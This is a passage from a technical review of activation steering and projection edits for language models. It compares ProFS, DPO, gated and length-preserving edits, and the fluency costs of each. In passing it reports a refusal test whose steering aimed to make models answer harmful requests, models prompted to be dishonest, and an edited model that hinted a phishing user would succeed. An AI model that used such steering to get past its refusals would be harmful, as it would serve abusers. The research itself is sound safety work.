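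The assumption that context cancels is doubtful because the toxic and non-toxic texts in a pair often discuss different things. The pairs come from *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which used Wikipedia sentences as prompts. GPT-2 continued each prompt normally to produce the non-toxic text, and the toxic text was generated with PPLM, which steers generation with a classifier's gradients. Uppaal and colleagues note that some of the "toxic" continuations aren't entirely toxic.

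### Reading the directions as words

To interpret a direction, Uppaal and colleagues compute its inner product with the output embedding of every token and list the tokens with the highest scores. For GPT-2 at layer 14, with 500 samples, they found:

| Direction | Top tokens | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu$ | comma, "and", "the" | Frequent words |
| First singular vector | Obscenities and slurs | Toxic |
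| Second | "damn", "really", "kinda", "stupid" | Toxic |
| Third | "disclaimer", "Opinion", "Statement" | Context |
| Fourth | "nation", "globalization", "empire" | Context |

The first two rows of singular vectors fit the theory well. The last two are evidence against exact cancellation, which would leave no context directions in the differences. They also show why $k$ must be chosen carefully. Uppaal and colleagues estimated the rank statistically and searched by cross-validation, then used $k=2$ for GPT-2 and $k=10$ for larger models.

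Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, repeated the reading on Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model, and found that only the middle layers gave mostly toxic words. The top direction of the last layer gave "Conference", "Broadcasting" and "Historic". They conclude that many layers encode toxicity too weakly for 500 pairs to reveal it. That may be right, but the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary and they list the tokens at only one end, so the formal words could be the civil end of a direction whose other end is toxic.

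### How close this is to DPO

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of answers to the same prompt, without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback needs, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains. For a prompt $x$, preferred answer $y_t$ and dispreferred answer $y_s$, it minimises the average of

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x)}\right),$$

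where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant. Lowering this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the dispreferred one.

At the start, $\pi = \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so the expression in brackets is zero. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ at zero is $-\tfrac12$. The first gradient is therefore

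$$-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,E\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_s\mid x)\big].$$

Uppaal and colleagues evaluate this in a simple logistic model, where an answer is one token and a single matrix $W$ connects the hidden state $x$ to the output embeddings $e_y$:

$$\pi_W(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp(e_y^\top W x)}{Z(x)} .$$

The gradient of $\log\pi_W(y\mid x)$ is $(e_y - \bar e(x))\,x^\top$, where $\bar e(x)$ is the average embedding weighted by the model's probabilities. It comes from the normaliser $Z$ and is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Over $N$ pairs, the gradient is

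$$-\frac{\beta}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^N (e_{t,i} - e_{s,i})\,x_i^\top .$$

Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, which changes $W$ so that its output moves away from the dispreferred token and towards the preferred one whenever the input resembles $x_i$. The direction $e_t - e_s$ is exact for one token, because *MetaSteer* (2026) shows that the gap in log probability between two next tokens is the inner product of the final hidden state with that direction. For whole answers, this holds only at the first token where they differ.

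The published derivation instead uses separate hidden states, $s_i$ and $t_i$, for the two answers. It still drops the normalisers, although they cancel only when the hidden state is shared. It also omits the factor $\tfrac12$, which changes only the step size. Substituting the factor model for $s_i$ and $t_i$ gives a gradient in which $B$ is mixed with $\mu$, context and noise. Uppaal and colleagues conclude that removing a clean estimate of $B$ amounts to a "denoised" DPO step.

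The argument supports a looser connection. In the paper's formula, the toxic directions appear on the right of the gradient, the side of $W$ that receives the input. Removing them there would give $W(I-P)$ rather than the ProFS edit, $(I-P)W$. The version with a shared hidden state supports ProFS better, because $e_t - e_s$ is on the output side and the first singular vectors resemble the embeddings of toxic words. But swapping the preferred and dispreferred answers reverses the DPO step and leaves the ProFS projection almost unchanged, because the projection only removes components and doesn't push activations in a direction, as a DPO step or an input-dependent mean shift does.

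Uppaal and colleagues also measured the overlap in GPT-2. They computed the actual first-step gradient $\mathcal G$ for each MLP output matrix, then the ratio $\lVert P\mathcal G\rVert/\lVert\mathcal G\rVert$. This ratio clearly exceeded the value for a random matrix, which would be about 0.04 for two directions out of 1,024, and it increased with more samples and in later layers. The overlap is still only partial, since even a ratio of 0.45, the top of their plotted scale, would put only about 20% of the gradient's squared norm in the subspace.

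We can infer little from this about full DPO training, which updates a nonlinear network over many steps. Lee and colleagues found that after DPO every parameter of GPT-2 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original value. The MLP vectors that promote toxic words were still there, but the model had learned to avoid activating them. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* and found that the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across all MLP neurons. DPO can therefore reach a similar level of toxicity without removing the subspace that ProFS removes.

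### Results against DPO

The main experiment used 500 pairs for ProFS and 2,000 for DPO. Each model continued the 1,199 "challenge" prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, which reliably elicit toxic text, and the Detoxify classifier scored the continuations. The experiment also measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and capability as the average zero-shot score on seven tasks, including HellaSwag and BoolQ. The figures are averages over three random samples of pairs.

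| Model | Edit | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Capability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | None | 48.0 | 29.7 | – |
| | DPO | 36.4 | 29.9 | – |
| | ProFS | 26.8 | 32.5 | – |
| Mistral-7B | None | 42.5 | 7.5 | 64.2 |
| | DPO | 36.4 | 7.5 | 64.6 |
| | ProFS | 30.4 | 8.0 | 63.2 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | None | 33.5 | 8.2 | 63.6 |
| | DPO | 24.0 | 8.4 | 63.7 |
| | ProFS | 26.0 | 8.8 | 63.2 |
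| OPT-6.7B | None | 46.5 | 14.7 | 51.6 |
| | DPO | 45.3 | 14.4 | 51.6 |
| | ProFS | 43.5 | 13.8 | 51.8 |
| GPT-J-6B | None | 45.3 | 13.2 | 51.9 |
| | DPO | 43.7 | 14.0 | 52.5 |
| | ProFS | 37.4 | 14.5 | 52.5 |

(For Mistral-7B, the paper's summary gives capability scores of 65.3 for DPO and 63.6 for ProFS, but its seven task scores average to the figures above.)

ProFS had lower toxicity than DPO on four of the five models, with a quarter of the data. But it raised perplexity by 7 to 10% on four models, while DPO raised it by at most 5%. Capability barely changed. On GPT-2 with 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187.

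The DPO baseline is weak, though. Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 medium on about 6,000 of the same pairs and cut toxicity by 54%, from 0.453 to 0.208, but they scored it with Perspective. Yang and colleagues used Detoxify and found that DPO reduced toxicity by 61% on GPT-2 medium and 62% on Mistral-7B, compared with 44% and 28% for ProFS. ProFS needs far less data than DPO, but it reduces toxicity less when DPO has enough data.

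Uppaal and colleagues also did not compare ProFS with a mean shift. The closest evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who subtracted a multiple of a toxicity classifier's weight vector from GPT-2's last layer. This reduced toxicity by 46% and raised perplexity by 9%, nearly the same trade-off as ProFS, but training the classifier took over half a million labelled comments.

On HH-Golden, whose preferred answers come from GPT-4, a judge model preferred the edited Mistral-7B to the original in 78.2% of comparisons, compared with 74.1% for DPO with the same 500 pairs. Covariance matching and the mean shift scored close to 50% on UltraFeedback, but the answers in HH-Golden probably differ more in style. The judge's choices aren't entirely convincing either. When asked how to set up a phishing site, the edited model answered "You can't" and then repeated at increasing length that the user could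 try and would "probably succeed", and the judge preferred this to the original model's answer.

### A later test on newer models

Duan and colleagues retested ProFS against their own variant, GLOSS. GLOSS collects candidate directions from all layers, keeps those whose top tokens overlap most with a list of bad words, and projects one shared subspace out of the MLP output matrices. The table gives the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity.

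| Model | None | DPO | ProFS | GLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 10.6 | 0.392 / 11.3 | 0.317 / 12.5 | 0.253 / 11.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 9.7 | 0.292 / 9.9 | 0.227 / 10.8 | 0.214 / 10.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 / 9.7 | 0.275 / 10.7 | 0.296 / 11.6 | 0.245 / 11.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 / 15.8 | 0.291 / 15.2 | 0.231 / 18.8 | 0.228 / 17.4 |

ProFS again had lower toxicity than DPO on most models but higher perplexity on all of them. GLOSS improved on both. Removing a random subspace of the same size left toxicity about the same, so the choice of directions matters. But prompting the model to check its own answer, which changes no weights, gave lower toxicity than ProFS on Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B and barely changed perplexity.

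### Flipped preference labels

Uppaal and colleagues also varied the number of pairs and exchanged the toxic and non-toxic labels in some of them. These are the toxicity scores for GPT-2 medium, which scores 48.0% unedited:

| Training data | DPO (%) | ProFS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pairs | 47.9 | 40.7 |
| 50 pairs | 47.4 | 30.6 |
| 500 pairs | 37.6 | 26.8 |
| 1,000 pairs | 37.6 | 26.6 |
| 500 pairs, 10% flipped | 42.1 | 26.5 |
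| 500 pairs, 30% flipped | 45.8 | 26.8 |
| 500 pairs, 50% flipped | 51.4 | 28.2 |

With half the labels flipped, DPO made the model slightly more toxic, while ProFS worked almost as well as before. The reason is algebraic. Flipping a pair changes its row $r_i$ to $-r_i$, and the right singular vectors depend only on

$$T^\top T = \sum_i r_ir_i^\top ,$$

in which the minus signs cancel. In the three-pair example, flipping the second pair changes the average row from (2,0,0) to (0.67,−0.67,0), so a mean shift would go badly wrong, but the singular directions stay the same. The cancellation is exact only if $\mu_t$ doesn't change. Flipped labels put toxic sentences into that average, but the toxic and non-toxic averages point in almost the same direction.

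ProFS is this robust because it hardly uses the labels. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that flipping all of them would give nearly the same edit. ProFS relies instead on the pairing. Like a mean shift, it can still pick up any other difference that recurs in most pairs, such as formality.

### Deleting a component is not steering

A projection sets a component to zero, which may not be a typical value for preferred text. In the two-dimensional example at the start, the component along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ averages 2.8 in the source set and 7.8 in the target set, so deleting it moves source activations further from the target. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* warns that an activation may not end up at a meaningful point after a projection, and reports that one model began producing nonsense.

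Step 2 gives ProFS some protection by making every $v_j$ perpendicular to $\mu_t$, so the average non-toxic vector already has a component of zero along each toxic direction. For the vectors used in the fit, the projection therefore moves the toxic average onto the non-toxic one along those $k$ directions, but leaves any difference along $\mu_t$. Without step 2, toxicity on GPT-2 fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the output was mostly nonsense.

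A projection also removes both the positive and negative components along a direction. Duan and colleagues found that if an MLP vector promotes toxic words when its neuron's activation is positive, it promotes harmless words when the activation is negative. ProFS deletes both contributions, including the one that pushes the model away from toxic words. This may be why the choice of layers matters so much. Editing layers 15 to 24 of GPT-2 gave the result in the table, but editing layers 1 to 10 raised toxicity from 48.0% to 74.6%. The rise fits Singh and colleagues' warning about erasure, but perplexity also rose, to 38.4, so general damage to the model may also have contributed.

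Yang and colleagues tested an edit that does distinguish the two ends. They sorted MLP neurons by whether their output vectors point towards or away from toxicity and by the sign of their activations, then changed the activations of the most strongly aligned 55% by 1%, always in the direction that lowers toxicity. If the groups are fixed in advance, this multiplies each neuron by a constant, so $W$ can absorb this edit too. On all four models, toxicity was at least as low as after DPO. On Mistral-7B it fell from 0.507 to 0.125, compared with 0.191 for DPO. The edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped somewhat less with the real text. A version that replaces the trained classifier with the average embedding of five toxic words minus that of five friendly ones was less effective, but still lowered toxicity on Mistral-7B to 0.239.

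## Why edits damage fluency, and the limits placed on them

In most experiments, the edits that lowered toxicity most also raised perplexity most. Four explanations recur in the literature: an edit moves activations outside the range that later layers handled in training, it changes tokens unrelated to the concept, it changes the length of the vectors, and its effects build up over layers and generated words. Researchers have tested the harm from editing unrelated tokens fairly directly. The other three explanations are largely inferred, because raising an edit's strength worsens all four problems at once.

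### How an edit disturbs the text

During training, a layer receives only activations produced by the layers below it, so training does not constrain how it responds to others. Rodríguez and colleagues give this as a reason to match the spread of the target set as well as its mean. The explanation is consistent with text quality falling as edit strength increases. In a review of earlier tests, Braun notes that GPT-4 and human readers both found open-ended text worse at large strengths, while MMLU scores fell by only a couple of points at strength 1.

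The direction of an edit matters as well as the distance it moves the activations. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on a suite of tests called SteerScope. Some weak edits improved scores unrelated to the target, and reversing the edit's direction removed or reversed these gains, even though the reversed edit was just as large.

Most words in a toxic comment are ordinary ones such as "the" and "because", and a mean shift moves their activations as far as it moves those of a slur. A gate that leaves some tokens unedited makes it possible to test how much harm this does.

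Length is harder to isolate. Adding $\alpha\delta$, with $\delta = \mu_t-\mu_s$, changes an activation's length according to

$$\lVert h+\alpha\delta\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + 2\alpha\,h\cdot\delta + \alpha^2\lVert\delta\rVert^2 .$$

If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $h$ and a fifth as long, strength 1 lengthens the activation by 2%, strength 5 by 41% and strength 10 by 124%. The next normalisation step scales the vector back down, which shrinks the original content to about 45% of its former size at strength 10. This would explain why damage is slight at first and then grows quickly, though the explanation rests on arithmetic rather than an experiment.

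The effects of edits can build up over layers when each edit corrects a gap that an earlier one has already closed. The collapse of MMLU accuracy after shifting every layer of Gemma2-2B is consistent with this. Effects can also build up over tokens, because each generated token becomes part of the context for the next. If the edit is below the last layer, attention also uses vectors computed from earlier edited activations. Braun cites a study in which one kind of steering vector degraded fluency when applied over many generation steps. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026), whose method randomly decides whether to edit at each token, describes accumulated drift in the activations' length or direction as a cause of repetition.

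### The best strength differs between methods

Rodríguez and colleagues measured the effect of edit strength by making Gemma2-2B write about seven concepts, such as "football" and "cloud". They generated 500 sentences at each strength, then used a judge model to check whether the concept was present and Mistral-7B to measure perplexity.

With Linear-AcT, concept presence peaked at a median of 87% near strength 1, where perplexity was 8.5. At higher strengths, perplexity rose quickly and the concept appeared less often. Concept presence peaked near strength 2.5 with the mean shift and near 5 with the classifier version of inference-time intervention. Rodríguez and colleagues take the mean shift's later peak as a sign that it approximates the optimal transport map less well.

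Linear-AcT may deteriorate so quickly because strengths above 1 amplify its scaling as well as its shift. A coordinate's slope of 3 becomes 5 at strength 2, while the mean shift keeps a slope of 1 at any strength.

Inference-time intervention measures strength in different units from Linear-AcT, so its peak doesn't mean that it needs five times as much editing. At its peak, it achieved about the same concept presence and perplexity as Linear-AcT, but at strength 1 it would have looked much worse. The conversion between the two scales isn't fixed either, since its best strength for toxicity was 8 on the same model and the same type of site. At strength 10 it still worked for "football", but a continuation about clouds broke down into repetitions of "cir". In single-run tests on TruthfulQA, high strengths more than halved MMLU accuracy at some sites.

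### Gating

Singh and colleagues gate their edits with a small classifier in the bias experiments and with the nearer mean when GPT-2 generates text. The nearer-mean rule is itself linear, because $h$ is closer to $\mu_s$ exactly when

$$\delta\cdot h < \tfrac12\big(\lVert\mu_t\rVert^2-\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2\big).$$

In the eight-point example this becomes $3x_1+4x_2 < 26.5$, which holds for all four source points and none of the target points.

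They tested the gate by removing it:

| Edit | Activations edited | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity, own output | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.7 | 22.6 |
| Mean shift | Source side | 0.33 | 0.16 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Mean shift | All | 0.28 | 0.11 | 32.4 | 23.7 |
| Mean and covariance | Source side | 0.29 | 0.09 | 30.7 | 24.2 |
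| Mean and covariance | All | 0.17 | 0.03 | 36.4 | 54.0 |

WikiText-2 consists of encyclopedia articles, so a perfect gate would leave its activations unedited. The small rise in perplexity with gated covariance matching must come from activations that the gate misclassified as toxic. Without the gate, covariance matching more than doubled the perplexity, while the mean shift raised it by only 5%, probably because the covariance map rescales deviations from the source mean.

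This is good evidence that editing the wrong tokens does harm, but the gate also reduces the total amount of editing and weakens the effect on toxicity. A weaker edit without the gate might have struck a similar balance between fluency and toxicity.

A nearer-mean gate has two weaknesses. It assigns every activation to one side, even those that resemble neither set, and it makes the edit discontinuous. In the example, the source mean is at 2.8 along $u = (0.6,0.8)$, the target mean at 7.8 and the boundary at 5.3. A gated mean shift moves an activation at 5.2 to 10.2, well past the target mean, but leaves one at 5.4 unchanged.

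Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two gated edits that depend on the starting position. If an activation's component $\rho$ along a unit vector $v$ is below a boundary $m$, the first edit moves it to a fixed value $s$, and the second reflects it across the boundary:

$$h\mapsto h+(s-\rho)\,v \qquad\text{or}\qquad h\mapsto h+2\alpha(m-\rho)\,v .$$

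Logistic regression supplies $v$ and $m$, so the fit isn't closed form, but $v$ points almost the same way as the difference of means. With $s$ at the target mean and $\alpha=1$, the example gives:

| Component before | Ungated mean shift | Fixed value | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 5.2 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 7.0 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The reflection barely changes activations near the boundary. Unlike the ungated reflection that swapped "horse" and "motorcycle", it can't move preferred activations back to the source side.

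Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then used the edits to restore honesty or compassion. All three edits largely succeeded. The uniform shift lowered scores on MMLU and two tests of open-ended answers even at its best setting, while the reflection preserved them best. The fixed-value edit reduced capability only when it steered Llama towards honesty. The honesty boundary separates honest from dishonest answers, but unrelated text can fall on either side of it. In this case, the activations of neutral exam questions lay below or near the boundary, so the gate treated them as dishonest.

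### Editing only inside the observed range

When Linear-AcT removes a behaviour, it edits only values inside the range observed in the source set. The fitted line is least reliable in the tails, where there are few examples, and a slope above 1 magnifies the error. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the source values 1, 2, 3 gave a slope of 3.5 and an intercept of −2. The line would move an activation of 6 to 19, although the largest target value is 9, so Linear-AcT leaves that activation unchanged because it is outside the source range.

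Rodríguez and colleagues varied the permitted range on Gemma2-2B from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit at all. For Linear-AcT, the full observed range gave the lowest toxicity among the settings that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. Removing the limit raised perplexity further, which shows that extrapolating the map does harm. The experiment doesn't test whether the edited values suit the later layers, because the rule checks each value only before the edit. The rule probably also leaves many tokens unedited, because individual tokens vary more than the text averages used to fit the range.

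### Solving for the largest safe strength

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, add the difference of means to each token's activation. For each token, they use the largest strength that keeps the edited activation within the region where target activations normally lie.

1. Record the last-token activations of prompts on which the model shows the wanted behaviour (target) and of those on which it doesn't (source), and compute $\delta$.
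2. Apply PCA to both sets and keep enough components for 40% of the variance. Let $C$ hold these directions and $y$ be an activation's coordinates in them. In the same coordinates, let the target set have mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma = LL^\top$.
3. Measure an activation's distance from the target set as $\lVert L^{-1}(y-m)\rVert$, the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a step as longer in directions where the target set varies less. Set the limit $\epsilon$ at the 95th percentile of these distances.
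4. Write $q = L^{-1}(y-m)$ and $p = L^{-1}C^\top\delta$. Adding $\alpha\delta$ changes $q$ to $q+\alpha p$, so the condition $\lVert q+\alpha p\rVert^2\le\epsilon^2$ becomes
$$\lVert p\rVert^2\alpha^2 + 2(p\cdot q)\,\alpha + \lVert q\rVert^2-\epsilon^2 \le 0 .$$
5. The largest permitted strength is the larger root,
$$\alpha = \frac{-p\cdot q+\sqrt{(p\cdot q)^2-\lVert p\rVert^2(\lVert q\rVert^2-\epsilon^2)}}{\lVert p\rVert^2}.$$
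If the root isn't real, no strength reaches the region, and the method uses $\alpha = -p\cdot q/\lVert p\rVert^2$, which brings the activation as close as possible.

In the eight-point example without PCA, suppose the permitted region is the circle of radius 1 around the target mean (5,6). An edit of strength $\alpha$ moves the source point (2,1) into this region when $25\alpha^2-58\alpha+33\le0$, which has roots 1 and 1.32. The method uses 1.32 and moves the point to (5.96, 6.28), on the far edge of the circle. For the point (4,1), the corresponding equation has no real root, so the method uses a strength of 0.92, and the result, (6.76, 4.68), remains outside the circle.

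The method always uses the largest strength, so it can move an activation that is already acceptable. For example, it gives the target point (5,5) a strength of 0.32. The limit applies only to the retained components, so an activation can still be unusual in the directions that account for the other 60% of the variance.

Vogels and colleagues compared the method with contrastive activation addition (CAA) at two fixed strengths, and with MERA, which raises an activation's component along the steering vector to a calibrated threshold. The table averages three tests of open-ended generation. "Success" is the share of answers corrected by the edit, among those that initially lacked the target behaviour. A negative value means the edit made results worse. Perplexity follows the slash.

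| Model | In-Distribution Steering | MERA | CAA, strength 1 | CAA, strength 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 / 5.96 | 0.15 / 9.38 | 0.41 / 5.54 | 0.38 / 6.05 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.60 / 3.63 | 0.49 / 3.80 | 0.26 / 2.96 | 0.28 / 2.95 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.55 / 4.88 | 0.05 / 7.41 | 0.35 / 4.73 | 0.11 / 5.35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.43 / 5.73 | 0.16 / 8.89 | 0.29 / 5.15 | 0.34 / 5.29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.56 / 3.69 | 0.31 / 4.53 | 0.26 / 3.20 | 0.15 / 3.28 |
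| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 / 4.60 | −0.06 / 11.93 | 0.33 / 4.13 | 0.36 / 4.48 |

In-Distribution Steering had the most success on every model, but only the third-best average rank on perplexity. Part of its lead probably comes from editing more. On Gemma-2-2B, its strength averaged 0.12 to 0.33 over all layers and tokens, compared with 0.08 for CAA at strength 1. On the refusal test, where the aim was to make models answer harmful requests, CAA at strength 1 had lower perplexity than In-Distribution Steering on all six models and more success on three.

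MERA's text collapsed on the refusal test, with output such as "Here" repeated between asterisks. Vogels and colleagues attribute this to large strengths that accumulate over layers and tokens. MERA's average strength on that test was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for their method, In-Distribution Steering. But on another test, MERA again averaged 0.28 and In-Distribution Steering averaged 0.33, and neither collapsed, so average strength can't explain the collapse by itself. MERA also used a threshold calibrated on spam messages, which may have been a poor fit for the refusal prompts.

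### Keeping the length fixed

*Householder Pseudo-Rotation* (Pham and Nguyen, 2024) found that in three 7–8B models, activations within a layer have nearly the same length, whether the answer is truthful or not. It measured only answer tokens, which leaves out the first token of a text, whose activation is abnormally long.

Their edit changes the direction of an activation and keeps its length. A linear classifier with weight vector $\theta$ first decides whether the activation $a$ is on the undesirable side. If it is, the edit reflects it,

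$$\dot a = \Big(I-\frac{2\theta\theta^\top}{\theta^\top\theta}\Big)a ,$$

and then rotates $a$ towards $\dot a$ by an angle that a small neural network predicts. With $a=(4,3)$ and $\theta=(0,1)$, the reflection is (4,−3), and a rotation halfway there gives (5,0). All three vectors have length 5. Gradient descent trains both the classifier and the network, so this isn't a closed-form edit.

The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2, with inference-time intervention (ITI) at two strengths:

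| Model | Unedited | ITI, strength 15 | ITI, strength 50 | Pseudo-rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 13.71 | 14.20 | 133.7 | 13.72 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 11.95 | 17.05 | 4,303 | 11.96 |

On Llama2, the pseudo-rotation also raised MC1 from 29.6% to 51.8%, compared with 33.7% for ITI at strength 15. The share of free-form answers that resembled the correct references more than the false ones rose much less, from 38.4% to 42.3%.

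Pham and Nguyen attribute their results to preserving activation length, but their edit also uses a gate and a trained angle for each activation. Perplexity on Wikipedia text changed so little that the gate may have left most of those activations unedited. A plain reflection also preserves length, but MC1 stayed at about the unedited model's level.

*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations within a plane. In a test at 10-degree intervals around the full circle, accuracy on standard benchmarks was mostly preserved, but it fell on all of them over one range of angles. Rotation doesn't change an activation's length, so the change in direction must have caused the drop.

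A closed-form alternative is to apply the mean shift and then rescale the result to the activation's original length, but the mean of the edited activations then generally no longer equals the target mean. *A Coin Flip Per Token* combines this rescaling with a limit on the component along the steering vector. Turning both off made the text consistently less fluent, but that test doesn't separate their effects.

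### Comparing methods fairly

At equal strength, two methods can differ because one edits more. It is fairer to vary each method's strength, find the settings that give the same toxicity, and compare the damage there. Makarov compares clustered maps with the mean shift in this way. Comparing at equal strength is still informative when there is a theoretically recommended value, such as 1 for optimal transport, or when a user has no data for tuning.

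The gating table allows one comparison at nearly equal toxicity, between the ungated mean shift (expected maximum toxicity 0.28) and gated covariance matching (0.29). The mean shift had lower perplexity on WikiText-2 but higher perplexity on its own output, so neither was clearly better. At this level of toxicity, most of covariance matching's apparent advantage over the gated mean shift disappears.

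Capping the damage to fluency and then comparing toxicity is also reasonable. Rodríguez and colleagues did this, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 1. But the comparison is coarse, because one method may use nearly all of the allowed increase and another only a quarter of it.

SteerScope plots side effects against success over each method's range of steering strengths. It tests instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 9B on 500 concepts, and the task is to introduce a concept, not to remove toxicity. No steering method was more successful than a good prompt without also having greater combined side effects, and methods without training generally did worse than trained ones. The table shows four methods on the 2B model, each at the strength that gave the best overall score. Scores are on a 0-to-2 scale. The number before each slash is for English prompts, and the number after it is the average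 for four other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR (trained direction and gate) | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Mean shift | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The mean shift had a third of the prompt's effect and reduced fluency far more. In the other languages, its effect stayed the same but the damage to fluency more than doubled. An edit can therefore look safer than it is when it is tested only on text similar to the data used to fit it.

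### What perplexity misses

Repetition can lower perplexity. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If half of the tokens repeat an earlier phrase and get a probability of 0.9, the perplexity falls to 3.3. Herbster and colleagues counted repeated sentences and phrases over conversations of five and ten turns. In the honesty test, all three edits kept coherence scores close to those of the honest model, but the uniform shift produced the most repetition and the reflection the least.

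An answer can be fluent and still evade or ignore the question. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scored relevance and coherence separately, each out of 100. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence. Answers from two kinds of prompt averaged 78.6 and 82.4 for relevance, and about 88 for coherence.

Perplexity barely rises when a model loses factual knowledge, because few tokens depend on it. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a text are names or dates, and an edit cuts the model's probability for each from 0.5 to 0.05. A perplexity of 10 would rise only to about 10.5, within a cap of 1 on the increase. Factual questions detect the loss better. On Natural Questions, for example, the nonlinear spectral edit reduced the number of correct answers by a third.

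Such losses do not appear in every test. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports virtually unchanged performance on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. Ten of the twelve maximum changes it lists are below 4 points, but the other two are 8.5 and 12.3. Both benchmarks also require only short answers.

An edit can also change behaviours that none of these tests cover. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, strengthening one behaviour could amplify a second, while strengthening the second suppressed the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so comparing directions is a poor way to decide which behaviours to retest.

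## When one map is not enough

A gate selects which activations to edit, but every edited activation goes through the same formula. The clearest evidence on whether one formula suits them all comes from the mean shift, because researchers have measured its effect on individual inputs.

### How much the effect varies between inputs

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, fitted a mean-difference vector for each of 40 multiple-choice datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions. They tested the vectors on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. For every question, they subtracted the other answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) from the wanted answer's. They did this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line, which they call steerability,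 is positive if the vector works as intended.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model towards the wrong answer on almost half of the questions, about as often as an unrelated vector would. Where steering worked poorly on average, the slopes often fell into two separate groups.

The answer format explained part of the variation. In some datasets the vector worked much better when the wanted answer was labeled "A", and in others when it was labeled "B", although Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the fitting data. A vector that raises the score of "A" regardless of what "A" stands for would split the questions into two groups, helping on one half and harming the other. In many datasets, though, the labels left most of the variation unexplained.

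*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found much the same on 36 such datasets with Llama 2-7B-Chat. The vectors moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Two properties of the fitting data predicted which datasets would steer well. One was agreement, the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the mean difference. The other was how cleanly the two sets separate along the line through their means.

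Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated this analysis on six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\frac{\lVert\mu_t-\mu_s\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_s+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_t}.$$

In the eight-point example from the start, this is $25/(3+1) = 6.25$. Across layers and datasets, its correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82, depending on the model. Some of this correlation may be mechanical, because one unit of strength adds the whole mean difference, so a longer difference raises both numbers. But agreement, which doesn't depend on vector length, correlated with steerability nearly as strongly (0.63 to 0.82).

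In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio closely tracked how well the mean difference recovered that direction, so a low ratio probably means that the vector points in the wrong direction. The evidence from real models is only correlational and covers multiple-choice answers, not free text.

### What a single map assumes

One closed-form map should be enough if each set of activations forms a single cloud, the two clouds differ mainly in mean or covariance, and the later layers read the concept roughly linearly. Any of these assumptions can fail.

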